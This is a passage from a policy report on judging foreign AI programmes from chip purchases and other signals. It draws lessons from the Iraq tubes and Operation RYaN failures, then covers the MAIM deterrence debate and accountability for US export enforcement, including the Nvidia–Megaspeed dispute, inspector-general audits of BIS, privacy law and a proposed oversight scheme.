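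Even two independent reports of the same purchase would not justify multiplying by 3 twice. They only make it more certain that the purchase happened. Suppose a source reports 90% of real purchases, but also reports one 30% of the time when there was none. One such report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which gives a final probability of 9%. A second, independent source of the same quality raises it to 12%. More reports of the same purchase can't raise it above 16%.

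Purchases and attitudes may also have a common cause. A new American chip ban could lead Chinese companies to stockpile chips and make the Chinese public angrier, whether or not a covert programme exists. In that case, an analyst who already knows about the stockpiling learns less from the anger and should use a ratio below 1.2.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. With the same purchase and the same survey, an analyst who starts at 1% ends at 3.5%, and one who starts at 20% ends at 47%. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios for AI programmes, so analysts have to guess them, and the results are only as reliable as those guesses. The calculation is still useful because it makes analysts state their guesses, which colleagues can then challenge.

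### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* attributes the mistake mainly to a purchase that analysts had misread.

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy, more than 100,000 of them according to Albright (2003). The agencies obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from them but thought they were more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets.

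The Department of Energy was right. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But army specialists judged them poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. The two main army analysts later said they hadn't known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq had based its own, but the agency declined because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

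Other evidence also fitted rockets better. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this kind to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges. The 2002 estimate treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances that Iraq had specified.

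Analysts had asked whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and every agency agreed that it could. To apply Bayes' rule, they needed to compare how likely the purchase was if Iraq wanted centrifuges with how likely it was if Iraq wanted rockets. The exact match with Iraq's rockets should have pushed the ratio of the first to the second below 1. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. But Iraq would have said so in either case, so the statement was very weak evidence at most and did not support the centrifuge theory.

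The WMD Commission faults analysts for becoming so sure of their suspicions about Iraq that they read contrary facts as deception. It doesn't fault them for initially suspecting Iraq, which had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991. It also found that the president's daily briefings had returned to the same topic so often that the reports seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from one source.

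An analyst who sees a large chip order should therefore work out what an ordinary buyer would have ordered, and decide in advance what finding would count against the alarming explanation. Chips are in one respect harder to interpret than Iraq's aluminium tubes, because the tubes' dimensions pointed to a particular rocket. The starting probabilities also differ. Iraq had no nuclear programme in 2002, whereas China's armed forces openly publish requests for AI. The uncertainty is about the size and purpose of China's military AI work.

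### Operation RYaN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a surprise Western attack. It called the effort RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers were told to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and campaigns to collect blood. By his account, they passed on alarming reports that they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then made Moscow more concerned.

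Soviet leaders also faced real hostility. In 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defence programme. The United States was also deploying missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow in five or six minutes, according to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*. That November NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise that this time rehearsed the full release of nuclear weapons. The World (2015) reports that crews loaded aircraft with dummy weapons realistic enough to fool Soviet spies.

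American officials argued for years about whether the Soviet fear was genuine. Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether it was real or "just part of their propaganda". A special intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect war soon. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of outside advisers with access to secret files, reviewed the evidence and disagreed. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015). Historians still dispute how close the two sides came to war.

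The board also described a KGB computer model that combined thousands of weighted measures into a single comparison of Soviet and American power. In 1984 the model's estimate of Soviet strength was about 45% of the American level, not far above the 40% its users considered dangerous. Such a score can look objective even though people chose every weight.

RYaN's designers made roughly the opposite mistake to the Iraq analysts. They collected many signs, but most were nearly as likely in peacetime as before an attack. Officials work late for many reasons, so a lit office window at night has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a thousand lit windows with the same cause add almost no evidence. The Soviets were right that Reagan was hostile but wrong to fear that he was preparing to attack. Radio Tokyo's harsher tone in December 1941 did precede an attack, so hostile language can occur whether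 or not a government plans to attack.

The Americans also erred in finding it hard to believe that anyone thought they were planning a war, because they knew they weren't. The board called it an "especially grave error" to assume that the other side sees a country's intentions as that country does. Similarly, Washington may regard chip controls as a limited precaution while Beijing sees them as the first step in an economic siege.

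AI monitoring allows more time to check a warning than RYaN did. Soviet leaders feared missiles that would arrive within minutes, but an AI programme takes months or years, so analysts have time to look for other explanations. They also have public records that outsiders can examine, and independent researchers risk less by contradicting an official view than KGB officers did.

### How US analysts express uncertainty

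The Iraq estimate led to new rules on how American intelligence agencies express uncertainty. According to the National Intelligence University, it was one of several estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether agencies expressed uncertainty properly, and in 2007 Intelligence Community Directive 203 set a written standard for doing so. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, revised the directive in 2015 and 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives two sets of terms for the same seven probability ranges and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

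| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The 16% in the example above would be "very unlikely", but counting the purchase twice would change the wording to "unlikely". The ranges also hide some large changes. An analyst whose estimate rose from 6% to 16% would call the programme "very unlikely" both times.

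The directive separates confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, from probability, and it bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. They might write, "It is very unlikely that the country has a covert programme. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one trader's account." The first sentence helps a minister decide whether to act now, and the second suggests that waiting for better evidence may be worthwhile.

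Analysts must also separate facts from assumptions, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their judgement. These requirements address the tubes error more directly than the table does. The 2002 estimate had already stated "moderate confidence" and recorded dissents, and better wording would not have led anyone to check the size of the rocket.

The latest public threat assessment, from March 2026, gives little idea of how such methods apply to Chinese AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China "the most capable competitor" and judges that it aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. It gives no probability or confidence level for that judgement and does not estimate China's chip holdings. China's 2017 announcement that it wanted to be a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 is public evidence for most of the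 judgement, but displacing the United States is a somewhat stronger claim, and either goal could be mainly commercial. Elsewhere, the agencies judge that Beijing and Moscow see Washington and its allies as aggressors, and could use force if they perceived a critical threat to their core interests.

### Deterrence that depends on detection

Mistakes about intent would be far more dangerous if states were ready to attack each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that they will be. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

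AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the argument that states have reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it could overpower its rivals. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project in either case, for example with cyberattacks, and a state that expects sabotage may decide not to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which fear of retaliation prevents a first strike. Under MAIM, a state would attack a project before it succeeds, so it first has to find the project and recognise what it is for.

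Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can reliably infer a rival's intentions. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud service. If the United States responded with sabotage, China could retaliate. States could also miss a real bid for superintelligence if the breakthrough was a new algorithm that needed few extra chips. Arnold cites the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 as a warning.

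He adds that progress could be too fast for spies to follow and that many separate laboratories would be hard to watch. Spying could also provoke the other side, partly because an agent who checks a rival's progress can steal its methods too. Each government might then strike early for fear that the other was about to.

High stakes make false positives more dangerous, because leaders will consider an attack worthwhile at a lower probability of a real threat. Suppose a leader considers missing a real bid for dominance ten times as bad as attacking an innocent project. To minimise expected loss, the leader would attack whenever the chance of a real bid exceeded one in 11, or about 9%. If the 16% in the earlier example were the chance of such a bid, this leader would attack, even though the project would be innocent five times out of six. A leader who believes that missing a bid would ruin the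 country would attack on still weaker evidence.

Like Arnold, MIRI doubts the proposal. In *Refining MAIM*, it criticises the "unclear and unmonitorable red lines", meaning that states could not agree on what would trigger sabotage or tell when a rival had done it. MIRI also questions whether sabotage would stop a determined rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Even without MAIM, a frightened government might attack a rival's data centres. They argue that states should make this danger more manageable by discussing red lines, agreeing on inspections and starting with limited sabotage before threatening anything worse. Their proposed red line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems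 design their successors without people. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond.

Their reply is convincing about the source of the danger but less so about the remedy, because states have yet to build the measures that would reduce false positives. Automated research would also be hard to detect from outside, since a data centre could switch from serving customers to running it without buying any more chips. A government can recover from a mistaken warning more easily than from a mistaken missile strike, so small first steps would help, but only if the other side recognised them as limited.

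*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But a developer needs good security to stop criminals from stealing its models, and a rival watching it build that security could easily think it was preparing to seek dominance.

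## Making the monitoring accountable

Monitoring can do harm at home as well as mislead a government about its rival. Prosecutors may charge an innocent scientist, and politicians or chipmakers may pressure investigators. Analysts looking for foreign hostility may start searching for citizens who have only expressed an opinion. Secrecy makes such failures harder to notice, even for the officials in charge.

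### Wrongful accusations and searches

The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations from American funders, and several of these cases collapsed. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after Energy Department officials said the form had not required him to list the disputed affiliations. FBI agents watched Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years without finding that he was a spy. He later lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in September 2021.

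MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged under the US Justice Department's China Initiative by late 2021. About 88% were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the others were abroad and never stood trial, so the lack of a conviction does not show that they were wrongly charged. The department ended the programme in February 2022. The official who reviewed it said he had not found that bias drove the prosecutions, but that the programme's label had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Chip tracing carries a similar risk, since analysts often link companies through people's names and shared addresses.

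Searches for foreign influence can also include people who have only taken part in politics. In an opinion released in 2023, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described an FBI analyst who had searched intelligence data for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search.

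### Political pressure on findings

Two anonymous former Commerce Department officials allege in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that the department stopped adding organisations to the Entity List. One says that directors took no action when enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia. The public record confirms a gap in additions of more than 13 months, ending in November 2026, but not the reason for it. The gap began while Washington and Beijing were negotiating a trade truce. A government may decide that a truce matters more than new listings, but it should say so, or people may assume that it lacked the evidence to list anyone.

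Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, Pentagon, State Department and US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, according to International Business Times UK's *'Not to Stab Each Other'* (2026). If the Treasury took part, these first three departments would have held three of the listing committee's five votes, enough to add a company, so the voting rule wouldn't explain the delay. Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* cites a Financial Times report that Commerce had held the listing back.

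Senior officials can also damage trust in a finding by commenting before investigators reach it. The Straits Times reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche said in late November that he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything but a good corporate citizen". His prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, so the remark doesn't contradict them. But if they later decide not to charge anyone, critics will be able to quote it as a reason to distrust that decision.

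### The dispute over Megaspeed

The argument about commercial influence concerns the second half of 2025, after BIS had inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked for a meeting. Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* reports that Nvidia told them Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could do so. NDTV Profit's *House Democrats Seek Records On Nvidia Sway Over Megaspeed Probe* cites reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, made the contact and had also called Kessler to ask why Singapore had detained the Megaspeed executive.

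Teter answered lawmakers' questions behind closed doors on 2 December 2026. According to a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Kessler had given him permission. The investigators told Teter it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case, which suggests they resisted. But a summary is weaker evidence than a transcript, particularly when the committee's chairman has publicly criticised the company.

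The New York Times reported that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the Commerce agents, according to Lau and colleagues. The order of events doesn't show that the contact caused the handover. Prosecutors can seek prison sentences, so giving them the case would be an unlikely way to help Nvidia or Megaspeed. But Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for about another year, and a listing requires far less proof than a criminal charge.

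Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. The two departments' joint statement on the case does not address the August request, as Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* points out.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged an affair with the Megaspeed executive. According to *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said Teter told lawmakers he had not known about the affair when he intervened. If that is right, Nvidia's top lawyer approached a law enforcement agency without knowing about a serious conflict of interest in his own company.

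House Democrats are separately asking whether family finances influenced Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's handling of the case. Lutnick, who used to run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, transferred much of his stake in it to his adult sons, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The Democrats say the firm held about $310 million in Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026. A brokerage may hold shares for clients or to offset other trades, so this figure doesn't show how much the family stood to gain from chip sales. In December 2025, the Commerce Department responded to an earlier complaint about data centres by saying that Lutnick had complied fully with his ethics agreement, according to TMTPost's *Democratic Lawmakers Demand Investigation Into U.S. Commerce Secretary's AI Data Center Conflicts*. Outlook India noted in November that no inquiry had established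 improper influence by Nvidia or any action by Lutnick on his family's behalf.

According to the committee's summary of Teter's testimony, Commerce also showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly two other Chinese companies, and Teter presented their position to US agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and the November 2026 rule is open for comment. Unlike a private call, public comments leave a record that competitors and critics can answer.

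### What each oversight body can compel

| Body | What it can obtain or order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Licence files on request; documents and testimony by subpoena | A disputed subpoena can take years in court |
| Commerce Department inspector general | The department's records; outside documents by subpoena | Cannot make BIS follow its recommendations |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Agency records and interviews | Cannot order changes |
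| Criminal courts | Witnesses and evidence; an acquittal | See only the cases that prosecutors bring |
| The Entity List committee | Removal or change of a listing | Reviews its own decisions |

Congress has an unusually strong right to licence files. According to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to hand over licence applications, conditions and supporting evidence if the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committee asks. Meeks and Warren asked for the H200 applications on 22 December 2025 (Reuters, *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*, 2025). Warren used the law again in July 2026 to demand enforcement records, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The public had to wait until November for Mast's figures, partly because a committee may publish confidential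 files only if the full committee decides that withholding them would harm the national interest.

The threat of a subpoena can get quicker results. Three House chairmen gave Huang and Teter until the evening of 13 November to agree to interviews or be subpoenaed, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). Both men testified. Members of the minority can usually only write letters. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Meeks will probably chair the Foreign Affairs Committee from January and should then be able to demand the answers he has been requesting.

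Mast also asked Kessler for the results of all end-use checks on AI chips in Asia that BIS had "conducted, attempted, or initiated", including any it had cancelled, according to RedState's *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026). Asking about cancelled checks was sensible because they produce no findings, so an ordinary list of results would omit them.

Inspectors general work inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the secretary. The president can remove them, which limits their independence, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

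A company on the Entity List has little recourse outside the government. It can ask to be removed, but the committee that listed it decides, and the decision to remove it must be unanimous. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the ordinary law under which courts review agency decisions, so a company generally has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a different list, of Chinese military companies. In that case a judge could review the evidence, found it weak and suspended the designation. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list two months later.

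BIS publishes some totals itself. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, the agency completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025 and added 142 organisations to the Entity List. BIS also reports granting 16 new licences to listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025. These totals help show how busy the agency is, but the number of checks doesn't measure how much diversion they find.

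### The 2026 audits of BIS

BIS could not have published a detection rate anyway, because it has "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026). The audit covers checks related to Russia and Belarus. Staff chose which shipments to check by their own methods. One employee searched the past 12 months of records, another went back five years, and none carried out a risk assessment.

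The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not find even the trip report. Of the 157 checks, 132 had gone badly or could not be completed, so the 71% record-keeping failure rate doesn't apply to all of BIS's checks. Still, those 132 are the ones for which BIS most needs a record. The inspector general had found similar problems in 2020.

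BIS replied that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks had results other than favourable, and presented this as proof that the checks work. The figure is correct, but only 38 of the 676 checks, about 6%, found signs of a violation. Inspectors could not complete another 94. These figures don't measure how many violations the checks missed.

The second audit, published in June, concerns China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks that BIS had approved in fiscal 2020 to 2024. Ninety-nine were still open in the system, and inspectors had never carried out 23 of them. BIS had also failed to put Chinese companies on its internal watch list after 13 checks with unsatisfactory results. The number of missed checks is small. It is more worrying that the software could not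 alert managers to overdue checks, so they learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

The auditors also stress that BIS checked fewer than 1% of exports (in fact, about one in 14,600). This share is a poor measure of BIS's performance because most exports are harmless goods that it has no reason to inspect. Neither audit reports separate results for AI chips, and both cover periods that ended before the large Megaspeed purchases.

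| Review | Recommendations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, June 2025 | 4, on staffing and on sharing licence information with other agencies | Commerce agreed with all four, then said it would not respond further |
| Inspector general, May 2026 | 6, on choosing, recording and following up checks | BIS accepted four and rejected two, one of which the auditors counted as done |
| Inspector general, June 2026 | 2, on supervising checks | BIS accepted both |

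BIS refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push inspectors to rush. Quotas do carry that risk, but the auditors had asked only for an assessment, and BIS already sets annual targets for its checks. The four recommendations in the GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) were still open in April 2026. One is that BIS consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments before changing licence conditions they had recommended. Officials from those departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without asking them, while BIS said it had removed only redundant or inconsistent ones.

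### Polls, posts and named people

An anonymous poll needs few safeguards beyond ordinary good practice. The pollster separates names from answers, deletes the contact details and avoids publishing results for groups so small that a reader could recognise someone. Tracking what named people post is much more intrusive, and classifier errors matter more. In the earlier example, a program flagged 1,200 posts as hostile and was wrong about 456 of them. A researcher can correct the total statistically but still can't tell whose posts the program misclassified. If an agency opened a file on the author of each flagged post, 38% of the files would be based on a mistake.

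In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their free-speech rights. It makes exceptions for records that a statute or the person concerned authorises, and for those within the scope of authorised law enforcement. The law enforcement exception is broad enough that it could apply in a counterintelligence case.

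American agencies can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records from a phone company. The ruling did not settle whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but it died in the Senate. A month later ODNI issued a policy framework in which it told intelligence agencies to document and restrict their use of sensitive purchased data. A later administration can change that policy without Congress. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China and other listed countries, so those countries face firmer limits on buying it than American agencies do.

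The donor searches used data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. Congress tightened the rules in April 2024 by requiring an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve most searches for an American's data. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a tied vote. The 2024 law extended the programme by only two years, so these limits depend on what Congress does at each renewal.

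The European Union regulates researchers more strictly. Its General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as sensitive data and prohibits processing them without a specific justification, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, €2,700 over an analysis of tweets about a French political scandal. The nonprofit had published files with data on some 55,000 accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them by political leaning. But the regulation does not cover governments' national security work, so it restrains universities more than intelligence agencies.

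Chinese users have little protection under American law and may face punishment at home. Researchers who study their posts should store the posts without account names and paraphrase them in publications, because anyone can find the author of an exact quotation by searching for it online.

### Safeguards for chip data

BIS has not shown that it can protect records of where chips are and who rents them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General tested the agency's export control networks and found that BIS had misconfigured critical security settings, mishandled classified credentials, and lacked the means to detect the testers' simulated attack. BIS accepted all 13 of the office's recommendations. Collecting less data would still reduce the damage from any future security failure.

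Avellar and Grunewald define the purpose of location checks as ensuring that chips stay within authorised places or jurisdictions, so a yes or no answer is enough for a licence that covers a whole country. The verifier may temporarily need finer data for chips near a border. Auditors also need some raw timings to measure errors, so a workable rule would be to keep these for 90 days and then delete them unless the chip is under investigation.

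A log should record who looked up which chip and why. An auditor who does not work for the people making the searches should read it, because a log that nobody reads would not have stopped the search for 19,000 donors. The auditor can pick entries at random and ask for the case that justified each search.

Cryptography can answer a single question without revealing the underlying records. Suppose a data centre has to prove that its Chinese clients together use no more than 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, but doesn't want to disclose each client's share. It could proceed as follows:

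1. For each client, the operator takes the TPP, x, and a secret random number, r, and calculates a seal, which hides x but prevents the operator from changing it later.
2. The auditor multiplies the seals together. The result is a valid seal for the sum of all the clients' TPP.
3. The operator supplies a range proof, a calculation showing that the sealed sum lies between zero and 12,000,000.

A common form of seal is g^x × h^r, where g and h are public values in a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying two seals adds their exponents, which is why step 2 works. If three clients use 3, 4 and 2 million TPP, the auditor learns that their total is within the limit, but not that it is 9 million or how much each client uses.

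The proof establishes only that the arithmetic is right. An operator could leave out a client or list a Malaysian address for a Chinese company's shell firm, so an auditor would have to compare a random sample of entries with contracts and power records. The operator would still reveal only a few customers' details to one auditor, instead of sending every customer's details to BIS.

### Standards for independent researchers

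Independent researchers can't issue subpoenas, but a mistaken report can still lead a company's bank or suppliers to drop it. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley and the UN human rights office, sets standards for preserving online evidence. A researcher saves the page with its address and the date, then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Depositing the hash with an outside body lets the researcher prove later that the copy is unchanged, even if they can't publish the page. This method would suit saved copies of the military tenders that have gone offline.

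Before publishing, researchers should send the company the specific claims about it and allow several working days for an answer. They should save the evidence before making contact, since a warning gives the company time to remove it. The published report should include the main points of any reply. Silence doesn't confirm the claims, because the company's lawyers may have told it not to comment.

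Researchers should date their corrections and say what changed. Epoch AI gives one range for the detection rate in its main text and another in a footnote. With a dated correction, readers would know which is right, and anyone who had reused the wrong one could fix their own estimate. Researchers should also disclose who paid for a study and whether the funder saw it before publication. Readers should be able to learn of C4ADS's government funding from the study rather than from a news site, though the funding doesn't make its chip counts wrong.

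### An oversight scheme for one programme

Suppose BIS ran location checks on 500 foreign companies that rent out AI chips. The programme would flag a company when too many of its chips failed to respond or seemed to be in the wrong country. BIS would publish these totals once a year, with invented figures here:

| Published figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Companies monitored | 500 |
| Companies flagged | 60 |
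| Flagged, then cleared | 45 |
| Flagged, violation confirmed | 9 |
| Flagged, still unresolved | 6 |
| Unflagged companies inspected at random | 100 |
| Violations found in those inspections | 2 |

The random inspections would give BIS an estimate of the violations its programme misses, which it now lacks. Two violations among 100 unflagged companies would suggest about nine among all 440. With nine more confirmed among the flagged companies, the programme's detection rate would be about 50%. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 82%, and the inspections would also miss some violations. Several years of results would narrow that range. BIS would also report that 45 of the 54 resolved flags, or 83%, were false positives. A hundred inspections a year would equal about 5% of the end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025.

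The inspector general would choose the companies for random inspection and audit the case files. A technical auditor, selected by neither BIS nor Nvidia, would run its own timing servers and compare the results. Both would send their reports to the committee chairman and the senior minority member on the same day, so neither party could withhold an embarrassing report. GAO would review the whole programme every two years.

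Investigators would have two working days to log any contact about an open case from a company, its lawyers or a senior official, and the inspector general would receive the log. It would have included Nvidia's August 2025 request, whether or not that request was improper. An official who overruled a staff recommendation would have to give written reasons.

A flagged company would have these rights:

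1. Within ten days, BIS tells it which chips or records caused the flag, unless a judge agrees that notice would endanger a criminal investigation.
2. The company has 30 days to answer with evidence such as serial numbers, power bills or a video tour.
3. Officials who did not work on the case decide within another 30 days. BIS may hold new shipments in the meantime but can't add the company to the Entity List on the basis of the flag alone.
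4. If the company loses, it can appeal to a court with the power to review the evidence. A lawyer with a security clearance examines any secret material on its behalf, as special advocates do in Britain.

Congress would have to change the law to allow the last step. Deadlines would also help honest companies, since 45 of the 60 in the example did nothing wrong and would otherwise wait indefinitely for their chips.

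Enforcement officials object that disclosure helps evaders. A smuggler who knows which goods or places BIS neglects can exploit those gaps, so BIS asked the auditors to redact details from the June audit, including the kinds of goods that nobody had checked. A low published detection rate might also tempt companies that had assumed it was higher.

The objection is sound for targets, thresholds and open cases, which the scheme would keep secret, but it is much weaker for yearly totals. Experienced smugglers already know how often inspectors catch them, and publishing the totals can't help anyone predict a random inspection. Smugglers may also know about a gap in the rules long before the public does. An unsigned paper that circulated in Washington in May 2026 warned that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy advanced chips. According to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI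 chip sales to Chinese firms*, the gap had been open for about a year. The paper was dated Friday, and BIS posted its new guidance on Sunday.
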